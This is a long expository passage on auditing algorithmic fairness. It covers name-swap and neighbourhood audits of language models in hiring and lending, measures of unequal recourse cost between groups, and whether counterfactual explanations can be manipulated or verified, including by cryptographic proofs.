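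Differences between applications can also make rewording the prompt seem to matter when it doesn't. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, new wording appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black and White names in this sample were attached to different applications. Once the researchers accounted for this, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) varied titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases as well as names on 2,484 CVs, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. But the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When both used the same words, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some tests, and in those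 they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. This result is compatible with the advantage for women that Gao and colleagues found, because a model may select more women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them.

An overall average can also hide differences in particular cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tried 80 Indian names on each CV and found no overall effect on scores, but scores differed between names for some combinations of model and job. An employer would therefore need to test the model it uses on the jobs it is filling.

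Deleting names does not reliably prevent bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could still infer applicants' ethnic background from CVs without identifying details, though this does not show that the models used that information in their decisions. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, mentioning a historically Black college was enough to bring back a bias.

### A neighbourhood audit of mortgage decisions

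Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested neighbourhood as a proxy for race. They gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The first version was unchanged. In the second, they replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area that had a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same, and the prompts never mentioned the applicant's race.

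Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. These gaps are far larger than those in the name-swap audits. However, the prompts stated the minority share as a number and included no credit score, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than a real lender's system would.

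Instructions against bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but giving it the role of a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general reminder of equal credit law increased Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The researchers did not use the prompt format these models were trained on, which may have changed how the models responded to the instructions.

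The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit that compared only refusal rates would have found very little. But its reasons for refusing differed between versions. One of them was "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. When the model refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it listed "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the altered ones.

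## Auditing how hard each group must work for a better decision

Two groups can have the same refusal rate even though the refused members of one must improve much more to be accepted. Suppose ten members of group A and ten of group B apply to a bank, which refuses four from each group. The refused members of A fall short of the pass mark by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and those of B by 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average shortfall is 25 points in A and 55 in B. If each extra €200 of income adds one point, the average refused applicant needs €5,000 more income in A and €11,000 more in B.

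An auditor who only counted refusals would find no difference between the groups. She also has to compare their recourse costs, meaning how large or difficult a change each refused person would have to make.

### Measuring the gap

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, described a way to audit recourse. Their program finds the cheapest change that would reverse each refusal and measures its cost as

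cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

where aⱼ is the change in feature j, and Qⱼ gives the share of people who have a certain value or a lower one. A cost of 0.25 means that the person has to move past a quarter of the population in at least one feature, for example from the median income to the top quarter.

One test compared two credit models, one trained on people of all ages and the other only on people aged 35 and over. Both were set to approve 10% of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second, so leaving them out of the training data made recourse much harder for them.

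They also compared men and women on German credit data, using a model that had no access to gender. The effort needed for a better decision differed between the sexes even among people with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. This comparison is narrower than the one between groups A and B. Applicants with the same score need the same number of points, so matching by score would remove the whole gap in the bank example. Matching can only show whether a point is harder to earn in one group than in the other.

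Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, turned the comparison of whole groups into a standard for models. They define a refused person's recourse cost r as the distance from her data to the nearest accepted point. Recourse is fair between the groups if

|r(A⁻) − r(B⁻)| ≤ ε

where r(A⁻) is the mean cost among the refused members of A, r(B⁻) is the same for B, and ε is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. In the bank example the gap is 30 points.

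Later work has varied the formula. *RAGUEL* (2022) uses the ratio of the two means, where 1 is ideal and a value near 0 indicates that one group is at a severe disadvantage. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) compares the greatest effort required in each group and looks for the training examples that widen the difference.

### Reading costs together with refusal rates

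Suppose the bank changes its model so that three more members of B miss the pass mark by 5 points each, while everyone else's position stays the same. The seven refused members of B now need an average of 235 / 7, or about 33.6 points. The gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 8.6, although three members of B lose their loans and nobody in B gains anything.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, correct this by averaging over the whole group and counting accepted people as having no cost:

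group cost = mean cost among the refused × refusal rate

For B, this is 55 × 0.4 = 22 points before the change and 33.6 × 0.7 = 23.5 points after it. For A, it stays at 10.

| Measure | Before | After three more refusals in B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates, A and B | 40% and 40% | 40% and 70% |
| Difference in mean cost among the refused | 30 | 8.6 |
| Ratio of the means, A to B | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Difference in highest cost | 30 | 30 |
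| Difference in cost averaged over the whole group | 12 | 13.5 |

Only the last measure of effort gets worse, and it rises by just 1.5 points because the three new refusals are narrow. An auditor who reported this measure without the refusal rates would still hide most of the harm.

Barrainkua and colleagues also distinguish deserved refusals from undeserved ones. Their term "social burden" means the average effort required of qualified people, again counting those the model accepts as zero. Suppose that in each group, the six applicants the bank first accepted would all repay and the four it refused would not. The social burden is then zero in both groups. After the change, the bank wrongly refuses half of B's six good borrowers, so B's burden is 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 points, while A's is still zero. This measure shows the harm most clearly, but a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused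 would have repaid.

A bank could also close the gap by making recourse harder for A, so Barrainkua and colleagues want auditors to report the worst-off group's burden as well as the difference between groups.

Even when refusal rates are equal, average effort can mislead about which group is worse off. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, give an example of ten employees whom a promotion model has rejected, five of each race. The mean effort needed to get promoted is 2 for one race and 2.2 for the other, but the second average is higher only because one employee needs an effort of 6. If an effort above 2 is unrealistic, 80% of the second race can still get promoted, compared with 60% of the first.

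### Equal distance is not equal effort

Suppose the bank has closed the gap, so that the average refused applicant in each group needs €5,000 more income. If members of A typically earn €50,000 and members of B €20,000, that is a 10% raise for A and a 25% raise for B. The required changes may also differ in kind. Barrainkua and colleagues describe a lender that advises a privileged applicant to earn $500 more a month and a disadvantaged one to stay in steady employment for another 24 months, which is hard for someone in precarious work. Gupta and colleagues included a factor in their method for how hard each feature is to change, but they set every factor to 1 in their experiments.

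von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, compare the groups' costs in a causal model instead, so that the side effects of an action count. Suppose refused applicants in both groups are 50 points short and €1,000 of income earns 5 points. By distance, everyone needs €10,000. But if members of A save part of any raise, and those savings earn another 5 points for every €1,000 of the raise, they need only €5,000. Members of B, who spend the whole raise on rent, still need €10,000.

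Von Kügelgen and colleagues also define individually fair recourse, by analogy with counterfactual fairness. A person's cost should be the same as it would have been if she had belonged to another group. The audit reports the largest difference it finds:

max |r(v) − r(v′)|

where v is a person's real data and v′ is the data she would have had in the other group.

A model can satisfy counterfactual fairness, which concerns only decisions, and still fail this test. Suppose a company gives a credit card to everyone with an above-average income. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are spread twice as widely. If a person belonged to the other group, her income would be twice or half as far from the average but on the same side of it, so the decision would not change. Yet refused people in the group with the wider spread need a raise twice as large, on average, to get the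 card.

In a case study on the Adult income data, von Kügelgen and colleagues examined ten people from each of eight groups, defined by sex, age and nationality. The largest difference was for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week. The easiest way for her to get a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, an effort the study scored at 67. Had she been an American man, she would have needed a professional degree, scored at 5.5.

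The model clearly required different changes from the two, but the costs are a poor measure of how unequal those requirements were. The woman's cost of 67 equals the number of extra hours, so the measure seems to count one more hour a week the same as one more level of education. A causal model does not determine how hard each action is. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) uses a measure of equal effort that includes the relative costs of different actions and limits on what is feasible.

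### Effort over several attempts

*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. In its example, two students apply to a school's gifted programme. Anne just misses the cut-off, and Dawn misses it by a lot. Both work hard and greatly improve their scores. Anne gets in on her next attempt, but Dawn is still rejected after three more attempts.

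Bell and colleagues measured how much total effort successful people needed and how many rounds they waited. They simulated a competition with 1,000 initial applicants, 100 places and 100 newcomers in each of 20 rounds. The selection met demographic parity, so the groups had equal acceptance rates. When the weaker applicants in one group started three standard deviations behind those in the other, its successful members needed 1.64 times as much effort and waited about 1.6 rounds longer. If the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard in each round, the difference in waiting time almost disappeared, but its members still exerted 1.6 times as much effort for each success.

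Their remedy is to compare applicants only with others from the same group and give each group places in proportion to its size. With equal effort in each round, this cut the ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and removed nearly all the difference in waiting time. Another method, which adds successful counterfactuals to the training data, cut the ratio to 1.24 but lengthened the extra wait from 1.6 to 2.5 rounds. Bell and colleagues suggest that this second method made the competition harder by helping more people reach the standard.

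Selecting by group may mean accepting people with lower scores, and the simulation did not measure how much the institution would lose by doing so. Selecting by group could also conflict with discrimination law if the groups differ by a protected attribute. The simulated applicants improved at rates the researchers chose, and Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset that records what real people did after receiving such advice.

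### Searching for subgroups

Comparing all women with all men can miss a large gap within a subgroup, such as middle-aged sales staff. FACTS, a method from Kavouras and colleagues, searches for such subgroups automatically. It first lists combinations of features that are common among refused members of both groups, such as "aged 41 to 50 and works in sales". It then takes combinations that are common among accepted people as candidate actions. It applies each relevant action to everyone in a subgroup, counts how many would get a favourable decision, and ranks the subgroups by how much the results differ between, for example, women and men.

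Some of its measures don't require estimating how much effort an action takes. One checks whether the same share of each sex can reverse the decision at all. Another counts, for each sex, the actions that would work for at least a chosen share of its members, and treats the sex with fewer such actions as worse off. Other measures use effort estimates, but they assign each action the same effort for everyone in a subgroup, so a bad estimate affects both sexes equally.

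Kavouras and colleagues ran FACTS on a logistic regression model trained on the Adult data. Each of these three subgroups came first under one measure:

- Among sales staff aged 41 to 50, moving into management would produce a favourable prediction for 40% of the men. No single action would work for even 30% of the women.
- Among white, married, full-time clerical workers in private companies, the men had six more actions than the women that would work for at least 70% of them.
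- Among white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and did not live with family, getting married would work for 70% of the women. No action would work for 70% of the men.

The rankings depend heavily on the measure. The clerical workers ranked first by number of options but 10,063rd by the share of each sex who could reverse the prediction at all, because that share was almost the same for both sexes. The sales staff ranked first when an action had to work for 30% of people, but counted as fairly treated when it had to work for 70%, because no action worked for that many people of either sex.

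A search through more than 10,000 subgroups will also turn up some large gaps by chance, especially since each of these three contained only about 1% to 4% of the refused men or women. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look, but should check any striking result on new data before accusing the provider of discrimination.

### What fairer recourse costs in accuracy

A provider could try to make recourse fairer by changing its explanations while keeping the same model. *Fair Recourse for All* presents a program that learns by trial and error to give similar people similar advice and to offer different groups equally effective options. Gupta and colleagues object to equalising advice in this way. If the bank told refused members of A to earn €11,000 more, their letters would match those sent to B, but members of A could still get a loan by earning €5,000 more, because only a change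 to the model alters what each group needs.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added the gap in recourse to the loss minimised during training. On four datasets, this reduced the gap by 51% to 100% in the training data but by only 0% to 55% on new data, and accuracy fell by at most 1%. For models they could not modify directly, they retrained with less weight on refused people far from the decision boundary, so that the boundary would move towards those people. This reduced the gap on new data by 14% to 100%, and accuracy fell by up to about 7%.

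Other researchers had worse results with the first method. On artificial data with linear relationships, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 86–90% to 66–68%, though it did little harm on nonlinear data. In one of Bell and colleagues' simulations, the decision boundary gradually turned until applicants had to worsen their qualifications to get accepted.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that a model gives individually fair recourse if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, provided that the available actions and the effort they require don't depend on the attribute either. But this restriction leaves the model with little information, and its accuracy in their tests was only 58% to 67%. They suggest changing people's circumstances instead. In the credit card example, a subsidy for the poorest members of the group with the wider spread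 would bring them closer to the cut-off without changing any decisions. Whoever funded the subsidy would then bear the cost instead of the lender.

Barrainkua and colleagues report better results with MISOB, which looks for qualified people whom the current model refuses and retrains with more weight on those who face the highest costs:

weight = 1 + α × N × (her cost / total cost for all such people)

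N is the number of people in the training data, and α sets the strength of the correction. The method does not need data on anyone's race or sex. On the Adult data with α at 0.3, it reduced the burden of the worst-off racial group from 4.56 to 3.01 with one search method, and accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. Every group's burden fell, but the gap between racial groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model. Values of α above 0.5 could lower accuracy.

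Making a model's predictions fairer does not reliably make its recourse fairer. Barrainkua and colleagues also tested a standard adjustment that gives qualified people in every group the same chance of acceptance. In the comparison by sex, the adjusted model equalized the chances by accepting almost no qualified people of either sex. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, found that giving some training cases more weight, a common way to make predictions fairer, raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both gaps are small, since the largest possible distance is 1.

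Cavus and Yardimci recommend a different correction, which duplicates or removes training cases near the decision boundary. It brought acceptance rates closer together in several datasets. It also had smaller average gaps in the number of changed features and in how far past the boundary the explanation goes, but the differences between corrections were not statistically significant on either measure, so the evidence for its effect on recourse is weak.

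### What an auditor has to fix in advance

An auditor has the same reason as a provider to choose her methods before she sees the results. She should write down how she will measure distance and effort, including how many hours of work she will treat as equal to a year of education. She could ask people from the affected groups how hard each change would be for them, and report whether the result holds under other reasonable weights.

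The auditor also has to decide which features people can change. The finding against unmarried men depends on treating marriage as an action, and it might disappear if she ruled that out. Once some changes are ruled out, some people will have no recourse. If the member of B who is 70 points short can never make them up, leaving that person out of the average lowers B's mean from 55 to 50, and the group looks better off even though one member has no recourse. The auditor should report the number of people without recourse separately.

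The search method may affect the result more than the kind of model does. Cavus and Yardimci compared three kinds of model and three search methods on five datasets, using 3,357 explanations. The gaps between groups did not differ significantly across kinds of model, but the search methods differed significantly in distance. A method that copies the nearest accepted person in the data put a heavier burden on disadvantaged groups, possibly because the data contained fewer people like them. A method that builds new combinations of values produced gaps close to zero.

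An auditor who wants to know how much effort the model requires of each group needs a search that comes as close as possible to the easiest change that would get a better decision. If she wants to know how much effort the provider asks of people, she has to use the provider's own method, even if it recommends harder changes because it misses easier ones.

Finally, she should name the groups and subgroups she will compare, the minimum size she will accept for each, and how large a gap she will treat as unfair. In the German credit data, Cavus and Yardimci had only 14 refused people in one group and 22 in the other. She should also count gaps in both directions. Their measure records zero whenever the supposedly advantaged group must work harder, so it could not have detected a bias against men, such as the one FACTS found.

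Even a carefully planned audit relies on the explanations it collects, and *Fair Recourse for All* cites a proof that counterfactual explanations can hide a model's unfairness.

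## Judging whether an audit based on explanations can be trusted

An auditor who compares how much people in different groups must change to be accepted assumes that her search finds the smallest change that would work for each person. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can pass such an audit even though its provider can offer one group changes up to 20 times smaller than those the audit found. In their seven other main tests, the hidden changes were 1.8 to 4.5 times smaller. The models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from their accuracy. The tests covered only neural networks, and only search methods that improve a candidate step by step and can stop before reaching the best answer.

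### How much unfairness an explanation can leave out

*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term for explanations that make a model look fairer than it is, and Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured the risk for explanations of whole models. This kind of explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the provider's model, such as a short list of rules. Researchers usually judge it by its fidelity:

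fidelity = share of people for whom the simple model and the real model give the same answer

High fidelity is weak evidence that an explanation accurately reflects a model's fairness. Suppose a bank's model accepts 300 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. A simple model built to explain it gives the same answer for every man but accepts 40 of the women whom the bank refuses. The two models agree on 960 of 1,000 people, a fidelity of 96%, but the simple model shows a gap of only 8 points.

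Aïvodji and colleagues looked for simple models that were at most half as unfair as the models they explained. They found some that matched the original models' predictions for more than 92% of people in data on American incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on reoffending. The credit card result matters least, because the original models' gaps between groups were at most 4 percentage points. In the reoffending data, the original models predicted reoffending at rates that differed by 24 to 28 points between African-American and white people. An explanation could understate that gap by at least 12 points, although it might disagree with the original model about nearly a fifth of the people.

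An auditor could not reliably expose such an explanation by testing it on new people or by waiting for the provider to update its model. The explanations did about as well on people the researchers had not used to prepare them. One explanation agreed with the neural network it was made for on 95% of people, and with three other models on 93% to 95%.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the opportunity for fairwashing instead. The auditor finds the least unfair simple model that reaches a given fidelity to the real model. If this simple model is almost as unfair as the real one, no explanation of that type and fidelity can make the real model look much fairer. If it is much fairer, she should give little weight to a fair-looking explanation. The result doesn't show whether the provider actually fairwashed.

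Hinns and colleagues describe another test, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, which compares fidelity between groups. In the bank example, fidelity is 100% for men and 92% for women. This gap would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, since an imitation built honestly may also fit one group worse than another.

A counterfactual explanation makes a claim about a single altered application, so a provider can't defend it by citing a fidelity score. The provider can still make an unfair model look fair (fairwashing) by choosing a true counterfactual that doesn't mention sex over ones that do.

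### The argument that explanations fail where interests conflict

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that auditors should not rely on such explanations at all. A provider that expects a recipient to use an explanation against it will prefer one that is hard to contest. It can choose among many, because a complex model's decision has no single true explanation. For the same reason, an outsider cannot show that the provider chose the wrong one. Even to check that the explanation matches the model, an auditor has to query the model, and with that access she can test it for discrimination directly, without the explanations.

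Experiments support the claim about choice. On German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations under a common type of model. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another. On breast cancer data, many changes to a single feature would reverse a linear model's prediction, but no such change would reverse the prediction of an equally accurate random forest. A provider's choice of model therefore affects which explanations exist.

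The premise about opposing interests holds better for contestation than for recourse, because a lender earns money from applicants who become creditworthy and so has some reason to give them advice that works. The lender may still want to avoid mentioning sex in its letters. Bordt and colleagues always treat a refused loan as a conflict, so their conclusion is more general than this premise supports.

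The premise that no single true explanation exists most undermines methods that score how much each feature influenced a decision, because the score depends on how the method defines influence. In experiments, four such scorings of one person's prediction differed markedly. A counterfactual is a narrower claim, which one query can confirm or refute. A hundred counterfactuals can all be true of the same decision, though the choice between them is then arbitrary.

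An auditor can use a single counterfactual as evidence against a provider, to establish a fault such as a refusal that depends on sex, but she should not accept any number of them as proof that there is no fault.

### When explanations save queries

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, so they are not redundant even when she can query the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied how many queries it takes to find out whether a model uses a certain feature, such as sex. Without explanations, the auditor can apply the flip test to random pairs of matching applications. If the model treats the two applications differently in 1% of such pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. For a linear model whose provider gives truthful counterfactual explanations, a single query is enough.

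A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the search measures distance by squaring the changes, the closest counterfactual x′ always satisfies

x′ − x = c × w

where w is the list of weights and c is a single number that multiplies all of them. The explanation changes sex if sex has any weight and leaves it alone otherwise. Suppose that, on a common scale, income has a weight of 0.8 and the field for sex has a weight of 0.6, and that an applicant is 0.5 points short. The closest counterfactual raises income by 0.4 and the sex field by 0.3, which adds 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5 points.

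The example also shows how narrow the result is. It treats sex as a number that can rise by 0.3, which makes no sense for a real application form. The result also depends on the distance measure. If the search adds up the changes without squaring them, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, the closest counterfactual raises income by 0.625 and leaves sex unchanged, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores sex.

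Explanations also reduced the number of queries needed to audit decision trees, although here the provider had to disclose the series of questions that led to each decision. On the Adult data, an auditor with these explanations needed 9 to 11 queries on average to discover that a tree used gender, while testing random pairs took 160 to 299.

All these savings depend on a truthful provider. An auditor can check with one query that a counterfactual reverses the decision, but checking that it is the closest one is much harder. Yadav and colleagues suggest querying random points closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. If the model accepts any of them, the provider's counterfactual is not the closest, but if it rejects them all, a closer one may still exist.

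Checking explanations can also take more samples than using them saves. Some explanations describe a region in which the decision nearly always stays the same. Verifying this to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while finding a feature that matters for 1% of pairs without explanations takes on the order of 100 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who suspect the provider of lying not to use these explanations, in agreement with Bordt and colleagues.

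An auditor can still use a doubtful counterfactual to decide where to test the model. If the counterfactual lies near the decision boundary, a small difference in points can change the decision there. She can change the recorded sex in applications on either side of the boundary and query the model herself. Any reversal of a decision is evidence about the model, whether or not the provider chose its explanation honestly.

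### What people can learn by pooling their letters

Recipients usually cannot query the model, but they can compare their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many decisions and explanations a group would have to collect. Their results apply to explanations that state a simple rule for a region around the recipient, such as "the bank refuses everyone with income and savings in these ranges". The explanation cards of Günther and colleagues state such a rule, but ordinary counterfactual explanations do not.

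To test the rule, the group needs other people who fall within the region. If λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. In a collection of 1,000 letters, about ten can test the rule for a region that contains 1% of applicants. If the region contains only one applicant in a million, the recipient's own letter will probably be the only one from that region.

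The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed this with an artificial dataset, for explanations that approximate the decision boundary by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. For some people, every such explanation is either wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

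They conclude that groups of recipients can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy. Their theorem shows only that, for every auditing method, some model and set of explanations will probably defeat it unless the group has enough data. They argue that the regions covered by real explanations of images are tiny, but did not measure them. They also accept that auditing can work when the data has few features and the explanations cover larger regions.

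### An impossibility result and its limits

According to Popoola and Sheppard's survey, Anders and colleagues proved that no method in a broad class of after-the-fact explanations can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that two models can make the same decisions on all realistic data but have very different explanations. The proof covers only three methods, which score features by how steeply the model's output changes at a person's data, or by a similar calculation. It also assumes that realistic data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

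The theorem doesn't cover counterfactual explanations, and it doesn't rule out that an auditor could find discrimination by querying the model with realistic applications. Anders and colleagues also propose modifications that make the methods they studied much harder to manipulate. The theorem does not prove Popoola and Sheppard's separate claim that after-the-fact methods cannot certify the fairness of a model's reasoning, though that claim may be right.

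### What each level of access can establish

| What the auditor has | What she can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and decisions only | Contradictions between letters, or between the letters and the type of model the provider says it uses | Whether most of the explanations match the model, and which ones the provider withheld |
| Free queries as well | Whether a counterfactual reverses the decision, whether changing a protected attribute does, and how refusal rates differ between groups in her own test data | Whether the same model decides real cases, and whether there are easier routes to acceptance than those she found |
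| The model, its code and its training data | How the provider says it built the model, what happens with other settings and, for some models, the easiest route to acceptance | Whether the provider uses these files in practice, and whether its design choices were reasonable |
| Records of how the explanations were produced | Whether the recorded procedure leads to the disclosed explanations | Whether the provider left other attempts out of the records, and whether the model is fair |

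An auditor can learn more from letters and queries together than from either alone. As Yadav and colleagues point out, if a provider answers all of her queries from a substitute model, she cannot detect this from the answers. But if recipients of letters give her their applications and decisions, she can submit the same applications and check whether the answers match. If the substitute disagrees with the real model about 5% of applicants, 59 randomly chosen applications give her a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The provider must not know which applications she has, or it could prepare matching answers. She also needs to know which version of the model decided each case, because the provider could otherwise claim that an update caused the mismatch.

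An auditor with full access can answer more questions, but she still has no correct explanation to compare with the provider's. Bordt and colleagues ask how she could object to a network design that works well on the provider's data, even if a different design would have led to other explanations. She can retrain the model with other settings and report how much the results change. It is then up to a regulator or a court to decide whether the provider should have chosen differently.

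Records are most useful for detecting cherry-picking, especially if the provider submitted its procedure in advance. They add little to an audit for discrimination, which depends on the model.

### Random and secret tests

An auditor can make her tests harder to anticipate. Slack and colleagues tried this on the data that had produced the factor of 20. When the search started from a randomly altered version of each person's data, the hidden recourse required changes that were only 1.2 times smaller. The factor was 4.3 when the search started from a completely random point, and 16.9 when it started from the average of the accepted cases, which a provider could predict.

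The random alterations also reduced the manipulated model's accuracy from 81% to about 75%. An honest provider's model would not lose accuracy this way, because the starting point of an auditor's search has no effect on the model. However, a good result from a randomised test proves only that those searches found no easier recourse. With DiCE, the difficulty of recourse still differed by a factor of 3.4 after a random start.

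The auditor could also keep her search method secret, because the manipulation in these experiments targeted a known method. Slack and colleagues doubt that secrecy is always realistic. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, publishes its standard tests, and fairness audits may well be public too. Slack and colleagues also leave open whether a manipulation aimed at one search method would work against another.

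If the auditor keeps her method secret, the provider also cannot check that she fixed it in advance. She can make this check possible later by depositing her plan with a court or supervisory authority before she starts and publishing it when she finishes. The provider then learns the method too late to prepare for it.

### Simpler models and complete searches

A regulator could require providers to use simpler models, which have less capacity for hidden behaviour. When Slack and colleagues used a network with a quarter of the parameters, the hidden advantage shrank substantially, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Limiting the features that the search could change also helped, with little effect on accuracy. However, this restriction is unsuitable for a discrimination audit if it removes protected attributes from the search.

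Slack and colleagues did not test decision trees or rule lists, so their results don't show how well those models resist manipulation. The better argument for such models is that an auditor can read them, which makes unfairness easier to find, though not less likely. For example, she would notice at once if a scorecard gave points for postcode, but she would still have to show that these points disadvantage an ethnic group.

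Bordt and colleagues would prohibit complex models only where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion. In other cases, they think whether to prohibit them should depend on how well outsiders can examine the model, which they consider an open research question.

Slack and colleagues also call for explanations with optimality guarantees. Wherever it starts, a search with such a guarantee continues until it has proved that no closer accepted point exists. It would have exposed the easier recourse in their experiments, because that recourse was closer to people's real data than the explanations the ordinary search returned.

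The guarantee applies only to the distance measure and permitted changes the auditor has chosen, so it cannot correct a poor measure of effort. The auditor also normally needs the model itself, not just the ability to query it, and the calculation may take too long for large models. When it does, a program can often still give a lower limit, a distance within which it has ruled out any accepted point. If the lower limit for one group is above the distance to an accepted point already found for another, the auditor has proved a gap without finding the exact minimum.

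### Cryptographic proof

Providers often refuse access because they want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check an explanation without seeing the model. A bank using this method first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's internal weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but it will no longer match if the bank later switches to different ones.

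With each decision and explanation, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof, which the customer's computer can use to verify that the bank ran the agreed calculation on the committed model. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. If customers check that they all have the same code, the bank cannot use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or different models for different customers.

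ExpProof also prevents the bank from choosing random numbers that produce a convenient explanation. Before any customer applies, the bank commits to a secret random number. Each customer then sends a number of her own, and the program uses the sum of the two to generate its random samples. Neither side controls the sum, so the bank cannot try a thousand seeds and keep the explanation it likes best.

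The system produces LIME explanations, which fit a simple linear model to the original model's decisions on data similar to a person's and report the features with the largest weights. For small neural networks, each proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and about 0.12 seconds to check. A version that first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision took almost five minutes per proof. The tested networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the tested random forests had five or six trees, so proofs for a larger commercial model would probably take longer.

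A similar system could in principle be built for counterfactual explanations. The bank could prove that a counterfactual is valid by proving just two predictions, a refusal for the real application and an acceptance for the altered one, whereas each LIME explanation in these tests required proofs for 300 predictions. Proving that the bank followed its stated search and ranking rule would take more work, and proving that no closer counterfactual exists would be harder still.

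A valid proof shows that the explanation came from the committed model by the agreed procedure, but not that the customer's data were correct, that the procedure gives useful explanations or that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could deliberately train a model to give harmless explanations for biased decisions and then commit to it. They also cite work on proofs that test a confidential model's fairness directly. An auditor interested in differences between groups might prefer such a proof to even a large number of verified explanations.

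Yadav and colleagues point to proofs of the training process as a way to address corrupted training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost models. The provider commits to its training data and model, then proves that the standard training procedure produces that model from that data, without revealing either. This would rule out a model that the provider had altered after training or trained with a hidden additional aim.

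The proof takes the committed data as given, so a provider could still leave out inconvenient records before committing. It could also train many models by the standard procedure and commit to the one whose explanations suit it best. Even a provider that did neither could end up with a discriminatory model, because standard training on genuine lending records can reproduce the discrimination in them, and the proof would still be valid.

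## Checking the effects on other people

Even if a provider proves that it calculated its explanations honestly, they can still cause harm when thousands of people act on them. When borrowers follow a bank's advice, they change who gets loans, and their records become part of the data on which the bank retrains its model. Other applicants may then be refused loans or have to do more to get them. An explanation can also disclose private facts about a person whose record the bank used to produce it.

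### How good advice can lead to more wrong decisions

Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying and refuses 100 applicants who each have a 20% chance. On average, 20 of them would have repaid, so the bank makes 20 mistakes. All 100 then follow the bank's advice, move just past the decision boundary and get their loans.

If their finances are no better than before, 80 of them default, and the bank makes 80 mistakes. If the changes made them as likely to repay as anyone else at the model's boundary, 50 default. Mistakes rise even in this better case, because the advice has moved people to the boundary, where its predictions are least certain.

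Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, proved this for any model that makes as few mistakes as possible without recourse, provided that people at its boundary are equally likely to turn out well or badly. The number of mistakes changes by

(followers who would have defaulted) − (followers who would have repaid)

if nobody's chance of repaying improves, and by

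½ × (all followers) − (followers who would have repaid)

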